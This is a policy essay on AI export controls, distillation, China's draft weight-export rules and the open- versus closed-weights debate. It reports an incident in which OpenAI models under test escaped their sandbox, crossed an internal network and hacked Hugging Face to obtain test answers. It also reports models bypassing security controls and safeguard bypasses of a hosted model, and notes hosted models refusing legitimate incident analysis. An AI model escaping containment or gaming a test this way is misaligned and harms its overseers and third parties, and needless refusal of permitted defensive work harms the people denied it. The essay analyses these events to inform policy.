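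The exemption for object code helps only foreign nationals inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. For users in other countries, the defence has to be that no part of the model leaves the server. But the case against Commerce is stronger than the analogy with object code suggests, because a person with object code has a complete working copy of the program, while a Fable user has only some text.

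The government's best reply is that distillation is already happening. Anthropic itself has counted tens of millions of exchanges that it attributes to Chinese laboratories. Export controls exist to keep certain capabilities away from certain people, and if a capability can leave the country as text, a rule that covers only files will miss it. This is a serious argument about what the law should cover, but it is less convincing as a reading of the present regulations, because the student model receives neither the teacher's weights nor its architecture. It is also not enough to support the June order. A laboratory that collects millions of replies might extract something valuable, but Legion's staff in Canada were not doing that, and the complaint that led to the order was about a bypass of the safeguards. The Harvard essay expected Commerce to argue from distillation, but the suit ended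 before the department had to do so in court.

Another theory, from law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that some individual replies might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained information necessary to make a controlled item. A Just Security article on model outputs says frontier models can probably already produce such information. Sending such a reply would clearly be a release, because the user receives it. But Lutnick's letter would have needed rewriting to rest on this theory, because it named the two models and no particular kind of output.

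Under the current regulations, the view that access is not a release seems the better one. A new rule or statute could give Commerce a stronger legal basis for controlling access. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical criteria for worrying models in its holding category for new technologies, so that developers would at least know in advance which models were covered.

### What remains to control after publication

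A licensing rule works only if whoever holds a controlled item can be made to ask permission before passing it on. Once a developer publishes weights, everyone who downloads them can make and share more copies without telling anybody. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that if the government tried to keep open models from particular foreigners, developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, which would end open access, and people could still get the file through an intermediary.

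Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For open-weight models, the controls have to apply before publication or to something other than the model file.

The most direct rule would require a licence to publish weights. BIS would first have to narrow the exclusion in section 734.7, and a developer might well challenge the change as a restriction on speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections anyway. The rule could stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model, but it would do little about Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai. As of July 2026, the most capable open models all came from Chinese companies, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*.

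Pressure on hosting companies would not affect people who run an open model on their own machines. The hardware for training the next model is another possible chokepoint. According to an article on technological power in Just Security, controls on chip-making equipment still cause real expense and delay but are unlikely to determine who leads in AI.

Some American politicians would go further and ban Chinese models. A bill Senator Josh Hawley introduced in early 2025 would have prohibited importing models from China or exporting them there. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how such a ban would treat an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, or a version that an American start-up has improved and someone else hosts in Europe. An enforcement agency would find these cases hard to handle, since neither company needs further contact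 with the Chinese developer.

### Penalties for distillation

American law does not explicitly prohibit distillation (Hansen, 2026, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*). On 23 April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, on foreign campaigns to distil American models. In it, the White House described the campaigns as a threat to national security and judged existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets inadequate for copying on this scale, according to a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*). The government could still use two general-purpose penalties.

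The Entity List is the Commerce Department's blacklist. American companies need a licence to sell a listed company anything subject to the EAR, and BIS presumes that it will refuse one, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Losing access to chips would hurt an AI laboratory most. A listing would also oblige American developers to block the company from their models, as Hansen assumes, but only if access to a model is an export, which the June order left unresolved. Under BIS's older view of cloud services, a listed company could keep sending prompts without anyone needing a licence. The laboratories that Anthropic accuses were using false identities, so a duty to block them might not have kept them out.

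The Entity List also works poorly for corporate groups. According to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*, OpenAI and Google legally supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, even though the parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely military ties.

The other penalty is blocking sanctions, which the Treasury imposes under an emergency-powers law of 1977. They freeze a target's property in the United States and bar Americans from dealing with the target. The law covers transactions and services as well as exports, so the Treasury would not have to show that a model's reply is an export. Its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the law prevents the government from restricting "informational materials". Legion invoked this exemption for Fable, and a company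 that used a sanctioned developer's published weights might do the same.

The administration has been slow to use either penalty over distillation. In June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). After the accusations against Moonshot in July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that new listings seemed certain. By mid-October Commerce had listed no developer of Chinese open-weight models for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). On 23 November Commerce listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. Alibaba denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted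 chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* (The Business Times), so this listing seems to have had little to do with copying models.

Congress has considered a law aimed at distillation itself. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced House bill 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, on 15 April. Its stated purpose is to stop foreign adversaries from extracting key technical features of "closed-source, American-owned" models. According to a summary by FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, the government would have to assess such attacks and publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", and could then put the attackers on the Entity List or impose blocking sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April. In mid-November Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it.

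何 reports two criticisms. The first is that the bill's definition of model extraction relies on breaches of a provider's terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. A company could in effect widen a federal offence by rewriting its terms. Critics would limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also worry that the public list could rest on AI companies' own accusations, and want the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each name. This would help the accused, who cannot see the provider's logs.

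### China's October proposal

China's draft of 16 October 2026 starts from the weights. It would require licences to export the weights of powerful models, along with their source code, architecture designs and important training methods. According to ChinaTalk, a model is covered if it meets any one of three thresholds:

- at least 10^26 operations of training;
- at least two trillion parameters;
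- a place in the global top ten for performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or a similar measure.

Other accounts of the draft mention training on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could harm national security or the economy. The Straits Times presents this as an additional condition, while Shivam describes it as a separate reason for control.

The first threshold would not have covered any Chinese model released by 20 October, because the largest training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the limit. The parameter threshold covers four models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. The effect of the third threshold is much harder to predict, since the draft does not name a ranking body and a model might qualify by ranking tenth on a single measure.

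The draft would not affect weights that are already public. According to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, China's Commerce Ministry said that open-source releases fall outside the controls once they are in the public domain. The ministry also said that exports involving open-source development would get automatic licences on registration, so a company about to publish a new model above the thresholds would probably have to register first. The interim registration form already has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing, according to ChinaTalk.

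If officials do grant these licences automatically, the draft would slow open releases very little. But it would give officials a procedure they could tighten later, for one company or for all. Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* similarly reads the proposal as showing that Beijing could stop open releases if it chose. The draft is also almost the reverse of the American order of June 2026.

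| | US rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | US order, June 2026 (withdrawn) | China's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret weights | Licence above 10^26 operations | Licence for two named models | Licence above any of three thresholds |
| Access through an API | Not covered | Licence for every foreign person | Not covered |
| Published weights | Excluded | Neither model was published | Excluded once public; automatic licences promised for open-source exports |

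China's approach suits a country whose companies have been giving their weights away, because its government can't intervene after the weights are published. The proposal would separately treat running a covered model on servers abroad as an export, even if customers could only reach the model through an API. Chinese providers that own the overseas servers could get an automatic licence for this too.

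### A letter stops one model and not another

Anthropic switched its models off within hours of receiving the letter. The next day, according to an article in Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with downloadable weights under a permissive licence and marketed it as a model without borders. A few days later, at the G7 summit, President Macron warned Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that other economies could not safely build on American AI if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight.

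Fable was shut down because one company in the United States held every copy and obeyed the letter before disputing it. The strength of the government's legal case mattered very little. A court might eventually have ruled for Legion, but users would have been without Fable while they waited. Even a clearly legal order from Washington or Beijing could not have retrieved the copies of GLM-5.2 that people had already downloaded. The same would have been true of Fable if Anthropic had published its weights on 9 June. People would have had three days to download them before the letter arrived, and section 734.7 would have put the published weights outside the regulations that the letter relied on.

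## The case for open weights as a hedge against concentrated control

Supporters of open weights see the June shutdown as a warning to anyone who depends on a hosted model. They argue that businesses, universities and governments need capable models that nobody else can switch off, and that publishing weights also makes AI easier to check, helps people defend computer systems and lowers prices. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others.

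### The July 2026 letter

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026, is the best-known statement of the case. The Trump administration was then reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). The letter never mentions China. Its signatories ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

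Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed the letter on the first day. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined over the weekend, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. The signatories include the security company CrowdStrike, as well as Prime Intellect and Nous Research, which both train models over the internet. Anthropic did not sign. Forlini reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that he opposed a ban on open models but was more concerned about chip exports to China, distillation and safety testing.

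Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that a company's business can help predict its position. Nvidia sells chips to people who run models, whoever made them, while Anthropic earns its money from models that only it can supply. The positions of OpenAI and Google are harder to explain this way, since they sell mostly closed models too. Forlini suspects that OpenAI was worried about the government deciding which models companies may offer. Since both camps have money at stake, their motives are a poor guide to who is right.

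The signatories defend distillation as a normal part of building models. They accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a problem, and want targeted legal and commercial measures against them. But they do not say which efforts are unlawful, so both a laboratory that had trained on Claude's replies and one that wanted to stop such training could have signed this passage.

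### A copy that nobody can recall

The simplest argument for open weights is that neither a developer nor its government can recall a downloaded copy. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* says the June order showed that Washington had a "kill switch" for American AI. It predicts that developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi will not fully rely on a technology that officials elsewhere can turn off.

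A provider can also withdraw a model for ordinary commercial reasons. SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who still uses Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly refuse to process material from real attacks. He can do this only as long as Anthropic offers the old model, whereas he could keep running any version of an open-weight model that he had downloaded.

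The protection is technical, however, and a government can still forbid people to use a model. If the US government banned Chinese models, an American bank with Kimi K3 on its own machines would probably stop using it, even though nobody else could delete the file. A bank in Brazil could keep using it. Open weights therefore protect people best against foreign governments and companies, and much less against the authorities where they live.

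The letter's signatories concede that the inability to recall open weights is also a risk, since nobody can recall a dangerous model either, and modified copies are hard to trace. They respond that defenders need comparable models, which is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

### Several hosts under one licence

The signatories also argue that a small number of closed models creates a few single points of failure. Customers of an open-weight model can switch hosts without changing models. If three hosts are each unavailable 1% of the time (3.65 days a year) and fail independently, all three are down together for 0.01³ of the time, or about half a minute a year.

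That calculation fails if one cause can stop all three, and Kimi K3's licence creates such a cause. Anyone may download K3, but a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell access to it as a cloud service. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot could refuse to sign or renew these agreements, and American sanctions on Moonshot could make it illegal for American hosts to sign them. GLM-5.2 is a better example for the signatories because Z.ai released it under the MIT licence, a permissive licence with no such condition.

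Customers can also reduce their dependence on one company by using several closed models. When Fable became unavailable in June, they could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, though they would have had to check that their software worked as well with the replacement. The case for open weights is strongest for customers who worry about the US government, because switching to another American model doesn't reduce that risk.

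### What outsiders can inspect

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems can be a better basis for security because anyone can examine them. R Street makes the same argument using ordinary software as an example. Linux, whose source code is public, runs more than 96% of the world's top million servers, and R Street credits public scrutiny for much of open software's reliability.

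Open weights are only partly comparable to open-source software. A programmer who finds a flaw in Linux can point to the faulty lines and propose a correction, but nobody can read a model's weights this way. Researchers who have the weights can still do useful things that an API doesn't allow. They can measure what happens inside the model as it produces an answer, or train it further to see whether it still refuses the same requests. They can also repeat a test on the same version a year later, without the developer seeing the test or closing their account. But all these tests could miss a harmful behavior that appears only after a rare phrase.

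Repairs are a bigger difficulty. Most administrators have good reason to install a patch from the maintainers of Linux, but anyone who prefers a flawed open model can keep it after the developer publishes a better version. This supports Amodei's objection to the letter. He thinks open weights are at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier.

When closed developers invite outside testers, they choose the testers and set the terms. Publishing the weights makes independent testing easier, but it does much less to ensure that anyone acts on the results.

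### The Hugging Face intrusion

Both sides found support in an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website distributes open models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. It had reduced the models' refusals and left its usual filters off to measure the most the models could do. The test machines had no direct internet access and could only install software packages through an internal server.

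According to OpenAI (2026), the models found an unknown flaw in that server's software and moved through the company's research network to a machine with internet access. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its systems to get them. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that the models were its own.

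Hugging Face had to analyse a record of more than 17,000 events from a security incident. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that staff first tried frontier models through commercial APIs. The requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Brookings quotes a fuller account in which Hugging Face named the models as Claude Opus and Fable and said they "refused a large part of that work". The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

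Others drew stronger conclusions from this than Hugging Face did. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the company used the Chinese model to detect the attack as well as to understand it. In its own account, Hugging Face credits the detection to its existing monitoring, which uses an unnamed language model to sort alerts, and mentions GLM-5.2 only for the later analysis. David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI adviser, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

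This advice seems sound. Hosted providers can partly solve the problem by approving defenders in advance, and OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users, but a company that hasn't applied before an attack may have to wait. The records also contained stolen credentials, which Hugging Face did not want to send to anyone. Even an approved user has to send its data to the hosted provider, but by running GLM-5.2 itself, Hugging Face kept the credentials inside the company.

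OpenAI's part in the attack supports another claim in the letter, that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". For five days after the disclosure, the public did not know whose models had carried out the attack. OpenAI had kept its weights secret and still failed to contain the models while they were running. But this does not show that publishing the weights would have been safer. OpenAI was able to deactivate and encrypt the unreleased model and block its own researchers' access to it. Nobody could have done that with a model already on thousands of other people's computers. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, adds that Hugging Face had a liable party to turn to.

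The claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers is a much larger one. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that open models give defenders an "asymmetric advantage" because they outnumber attackers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*. But outnumbering attackers doesn't guarantee an advantage, because defenders have to patch every machine and an attacker needs only one they missed. On the other hand, a software company can search its own code for flaws before attackers see the product.

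R Street also points to two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle. Both ran older open models on code in which Anthropic's Mythos had found flaws, and got comparable results. Together with the Hugging Face case, this suggests that defenders can do serious work with open models, although searching code already known to contain flaws is easier than searching it for the first time. Neither case provides much evidence about whether attackers gain more.

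### Why open models are cheaper

R Street puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of the leading American models at roughly a fifth of the price. A company that spends $100,000 a month on a frontier model would save about $80,000 by switching, if the cheaper model worked equally well. Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, which builds its product on other companies' models, told Forlini that Chinese models could put some welcome pressure on prices.

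Brookings adds that running a model locally avoids the delay of sending data to a cloud and back. A few tens of milliseconds can matter for a search-and-rescue drone or an electric car. This is a good reason to publish small models, but not models the size of Kimi K3, which are too large to run in a car.

Part of the saving on large models comes from hosts not having to pay for training. A company that hosts GLM-5.2 has to cover only its chips, electricity and staff. If several hosts compete, the price should fall towards those costs. Customers benefit, but the developer gets little of the money it needs for its next model. Moonshot's licence condition for large hosts looks like an attempt to recover some of that money.

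### The hardware for Kimi K3

Moonshot's model card gives Kimi K3 2.8 trillion parameters and says that the company trained it to work with weights of 4 bits each. That is half a byte per weight, so the file is much smaller than it would be at one byte per weight:

2.8 × 10¹² weights × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

At 1,400 gigabytes, the weights alone need at least eighteen processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, such as Nvidia's H100. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026), partly because the format stores extra scaling numbers alongside the weights. That raises the minimum to twenty processors. Servers usually have eight, so a buyer would need three servers, or 24 processors, which would leave some memory for users' conversations.

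The model uses only 104 billion parameters, less than 4% of the total, to process each token. This saves a great deal of computation but no memory, because the next token may need different parameters. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per processor, 24 processors cost about $420,000 a year, whether they serve one person or hundreds.

Supporters of open weights can reasonably reply that newer chips have more memory, and that one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 processors can hold the whole model. Organisations can share a server or pay a host. Many jobs don't need the largest model. One reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a victim with little money could analyse an attack with a Qwen model of 27 billion parameters. Its weights take up 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so they fit on a good gaming graphics card.

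Even so, the companies, universities and governments that can afford the machines get most of the independence.

### Who pays for the next model

The letter opens with a comparison to the open-source software movement of the 1980s. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, argues that this comparison misses the main cost of AI. Programmers can contribute their own time to a software project, but training a large model also requires expensive hardware and energy, and somebody has to pay for them.

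An H100 can do perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the size of the largest Chinese runs, takes about 14 million processor-hours. At the same assumed $2 an hour, that costs $28 million, as much as renting the three servers for K3 for 66 years. This rough estimate leaves out failed experiments, data and salaries.

Artzi thinks the question matters even more if the accusations of distillation are true, because the developers of open models would then be relying partly on work that closed companies paid for. If cheap open models reduced closed companies' revenue, those companies would have less to spend on the models that others learn from. This problem would be more serious if open models depend heavily on distillation.

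Brookings answers that companies can earn money from open models by adapting them for customers, hosting them and building agents on them. It cites Linux and Android as evidence that open systems can support very profitable businesses, though it admits that investors have put far less money into open-weight companies than into OpenAI and Anthropic. Google could afford to give Android away because the phones brought people to its other services. The Android example therefore supports relying on a rich sponsor with something else to sell, and such a sponsor can withdraw its support.

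### Sponsors with their own plans

Meta has already changed its mind about open weights twice. Its Llama models were for years the best-known American open-weight family. In April 2026 Meta introduced Llama's successor, Muse Spark, with closed weights, Axios reported. It signed the letter in July and released Muse Glimmer with open weights on 10 August. People who had built on Llama kept their copies throughout but had no influence on these decisions.

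Chinese companies now supply many of the open models that others build on. Their models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, and developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. These all depend on pre-training that Alibaba paid for, so they offer less variety than one might expect from their number. Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of its newest Qwen model also affects their makers.

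Artzi suspects that Chinese industrial policy supports the country's open-model laboratories, but says outsiders cannot tell how much the laboratories depend on the state. If he is right, the supply of open models could continue at a loss for as long as Beijing finds it useful. R Street acknowledges that Beijing may restrict access to the best Chinese models, and treats this as a reason for the United States to build more open models. Brookings also wants American companies to compete in open models. More sponsors in more countries would reduce dependence on any one of them, but someone would still have to pay for the additional models.

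### Nvidia and the main distribution site

Hugging Face is itself a point of concentration. Its site has more than 18 million users and over 3 million models, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face*. *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI and turned down $500 million from Nvidia in 2025. In the summer of 2026, Delangue approached Nvidia because Hugging Face needed more resources and scale. On 2 September Nvidia agreed to buy the company for about $12.9 billion, including up to $1 billion to retain staff. In early December the deal had not yet closed, and Nvidia expected it to close in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*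 (2026).

In a filing with the US financial regulator, Nvidia committed to letting people upload and download the models they choose and to supporting other companies' chips. This fits its commercial interest, because more open models mean more demand for chips. Huang had also promised this publicly, but The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that he resigned in November, so other managers will have to carry out the promise.

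People can put open weights on another site if Hugging Face removes them. Moonshot's page for K3 already links to ModelScope, another site for sharing models. A popular model would therefore survive the loss of Hugging Face, but one with few downloads might disappear. Developers would also lose the place where most people look for models.

### How long the protection lasts

Open weights protect people against losing a capability they already have. Someone who has a copy of K3 and can afford to run it can keep using it if Moonshot goes bankrupt, Beijing restricts exports or Nvidia closes Hugging Face. They can also fine-tune it for new work for far less than pre-training costs. For an office that uses a model to translate documents or sort correspondence, this may be enough for years.

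Access to K3's weights does not give users the means to make its successor. A few companies still decide whether to train one and whether to publish it, and governments can interfere with the chip supply. The US rule of November 2026 requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify the end users, and adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. The US government cannot use the rule to recall K3, but the rule can make K4 slower and more expensive to train.

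A published model doesn't improve on its own, which matters most to people whose opponents keep improving. If another company is attacked in 2028 as Hugging Face was, its staff could still use GLM-5.2 to read the records, and no provider could refuse them. But the attackers may be using a model two years newer, and the staff will have something comparable only if somebody has paid to train it and chosen to publish it.

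## The case for closed access as a safety and security measure

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can control who uses the model for as long as it runs it. Publishing the weights permanently gives up that control, because anyone can then use the model. The safety case for closed access depends on how well developers use this control, and in 2026 their record was mixed.

### What a developer can do while it holds the weights

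Every request to a hosted model passes through machines that the developer or its hosting partner controls, so they have several chances to stop it. The developer can check a customer's identity before opening an account and ask for stronger proof before allowing riskier work. When a prompt arrives, a filter (often a smaller model trained to spot harmful requests) can block it. The main model may refuse to answer. A second filter can read the reply and cut it off partway through.

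Filters miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Security researchers made similar complaints about Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, and the same problem stopped Hugging Face from using hosted models to study a break-in at the company.

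A request for a working exploit is much more likely to be innocent if it comes from a security company the developer has checked than from an anonymous account. The developer can therefore loosen its filter for that company and keep it strict for everyone else.

The developer can also compare requests across accounts. If someone splits a harmful task into ten questions that each look harmless, the developer may see from the records that one customer asked all ten. Limits on volume help because people who attack safeguards usually need many attempts. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of working, the chance of at least one success is about 1% after ten attempts and 99% after 5,000. A developer can close an account after a few dozen suspicious requests, but can't count or limit attempts on a model running on someone's private machine. Limits on each account aren't enough on their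 own, because users can spread requests over many accounts, as the Chinese laboratories did with tens of thousands, so the developer also needs to search for patterns across accounts.

Finally, a closed developer can repair or withdraw a model after release. Anthropic took a few hours to withdraw Fable 5 in June. When it brought the model back on 1 July with more safeguards, every customer got the new version at once and nobody could keep the old one. Supporters of open weights object to this power when a government directs it, but it would also be useful if a model turned out to be dangerous.

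Of these protections, only the model's training to refuse comes with downloaded weights. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* describes such guardrails as trivial to remove from an open-weight model. DeepSeek seems to accept much of this. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that, in a policy published on 3 December 2026, the company said it would test models intended for open release without the protections it adds to its own website and API.

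### Why publication gives a reason to wait

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator with public weights, had already been released when people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down, but Transformer says that it still circulates.

In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's open-weight model to allow more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to his post as reproduced in Awesome Capital's *OpenAI CEO* (2025). OpenAI released the model the following month.

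A developer can have good reason to wait even if it thinks the model is probably safe. Suppose that publishing a model would bring benefits worth 100, in whatever unit one likes, and that a few months of testing would reduce this to 90. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publication would cause harm worth 1,000. If the tests always gave the right answer, the two choices would be worth:

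publish now = 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 80

test first, and publish only if safe = 0.98 × 90 = 88.2

Testing a model before publishing it is better than publishing it immediately, which is still better than never publishing it. Waiting has what economists call option value, the advantage of keeping a choice open, because a developer can always publish later but can't undo publication.

The result depends heavily on how well the tests detect dangerous models. If they missed half of them, testing first would be worth 0.99 × 90 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 79.1, slightly less than publishing at once. Waiting also achieves less if another company is about to publish an equally capable model. Once the tests have shown what they can, further delay has only drawbacks. This is a good argument for a pause before publication, but it doesn't justify keeping every model closed permanently.

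### Amodei's reply to the open letter

Anthropic published Dario Amodei's reply to Microsoft's open letter on 27 July 2026, three days after the letter's date. In it, he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agrees with the letter's signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses.

His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He says this danger doesn't depend on whether the models are open, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security ministry.

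Open weights matter more to Amodei's second fear, that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems (roughly, that they will pursue aims their developers didn't intend). He thinks open models may be riskier here because it is hard to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them. But he sees no point in forbidding American businesses to use them, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

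He proposes three measures. The United States should stop selling China powerful chips and chip-making equipment, and crack down on smuggling. It should also act against industrial-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He wants to use the tests to settle whether open models are more dangerous, and mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make open models safer.

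This is a reasonable position, but the third measure could be harder on open models than it sounds. Testers would have to examine an open model with its refusals trained away, while they could examine a closed model with its filters running. If two models had identical abilities, the open one would therefore be more likely to fail. Amodei doesn't say who would set the pass mark or what would happen to a model that missed it. If failing models could not be released, the rule would prevent some open releases without banning open weights as a category. It would also have to bind companies such as Moonshot. Amodei accepts that testing would need to be global, and hopes that China would cooperate at least on biological weapons, because China would be in danger too.

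He also disputes the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argues, a capable model might quickly help somebody turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even if everything went well. He raises this as a concern that testing should examine. It doesn't apply as easily to software, where a company can sometimes publish a patch within days, so a developer could sensibly reach different conclusions about biology and software, even for the same model.

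OpenAI publicly took the other side by signing the letter. The day before, its president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune (2026). Yet OpenAI lets only approved organisations use its specialised hacking models, so its practice on the most dangerous abilities is much closer to Anthropic's position than its signature suggests. Google also signed the letter while keeping its leading Gemini models closed.

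Some Chinese developers have taken similar precautions. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models would become able to do real harm, first in hacking and soon in biology. These companies were also responding to Beijing's proposed export controls, so safety wasn't their only motive.

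### Customers in Singapore

Customer checks are limited by the rules they enforce. OpenAI and Google broke no law by serving the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Both OpenAI and Google confirmed the sales to the Financial Times, which reported them on 9 July 2026. Alibaba is contesting its place on the Pentagon's list in court.

The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* reports that OpenAI permits some Chinese-owned companies to use its models in places where it can enforce its safeguards. The sales did not involve false identities, and OpenAI said that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access". Google relied on terms of use that forbid distillation, but conceded that geographic limits can't fully prevent it. In June, OpenAI suspended users connected with Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation. 최's *오픈AI·구글,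 美 국방부 블랙리스트 中 기업에 AI 모델 판매* reports that OpenAI disclosed the suspensions after the Financial Times had begun its enquiries.

Anthropic has the strictest policy of the three. It bars Chinese companies and the foreign businesses they own, and in early July it closed a loophole that some had been using. Yet Anthropic counted almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts in the campaign it attributed to Alibaba. Its stricter policy seems to have led determined customers to use deception.

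Supporters of closed access can reply that OpenAI cut off the Alibaba users once it became suspicious, which it couldn't have done if they had downloaded the weights. Better checks are also possible. The Atlantic Council recommends that resellers and business customers disclose their real owners, and that governments track the people who run restricted companies, because spyware makers have long escaped controls by setting up subsidiaries in other countries. Such checks would make access slower and more expensive for a laboratory but wouldn't necessarily prevent it, since the laboratory could also buy transcripts from somebody else's customers.

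### When safeguards fail

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, said that a general release of abilities like those of its Mythos models would need highly robust protection against misuse. The company acknowledged that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built such protection. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public, and within three days of that release the government ordered the suspension over a bypass. Anthropic may have been finishing the safeguards when it wrote the June post, but the timing doesn't inspire much confidence.

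Its best answer is that it could repair Fable and an open developer could not have. Imperfect safeguards also stop many people who lack the skill or patience to get past them. Both points are fair, but a repair doesn't take back answers the model has already given. If a skilled attacker needs only one working exploit and gets it before the developer notices, withdrawing the model afterwards achieves little. Closed access is therefore likely to work better against repeated or clumsy misuse than against a careful attacker with a single aim.

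Safeguards on customers' requests also don't cover a developer's own tests. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company held their weights and had deliberately turned off its usual filters. Ding and Anderson say that Anthropic also reported incidents over the summer in which its models got past security controls and attacked outside websites.

### Claims that only the developer can check

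Outsiders mostly have to take a closed developer's word for how often its filters fail, how many accounts it closes and how much misuse it finds. The open letter's signatories have a good point that closed models can fail without anyone outside noticing. A company has little reason to publicize what its safeguards missed.

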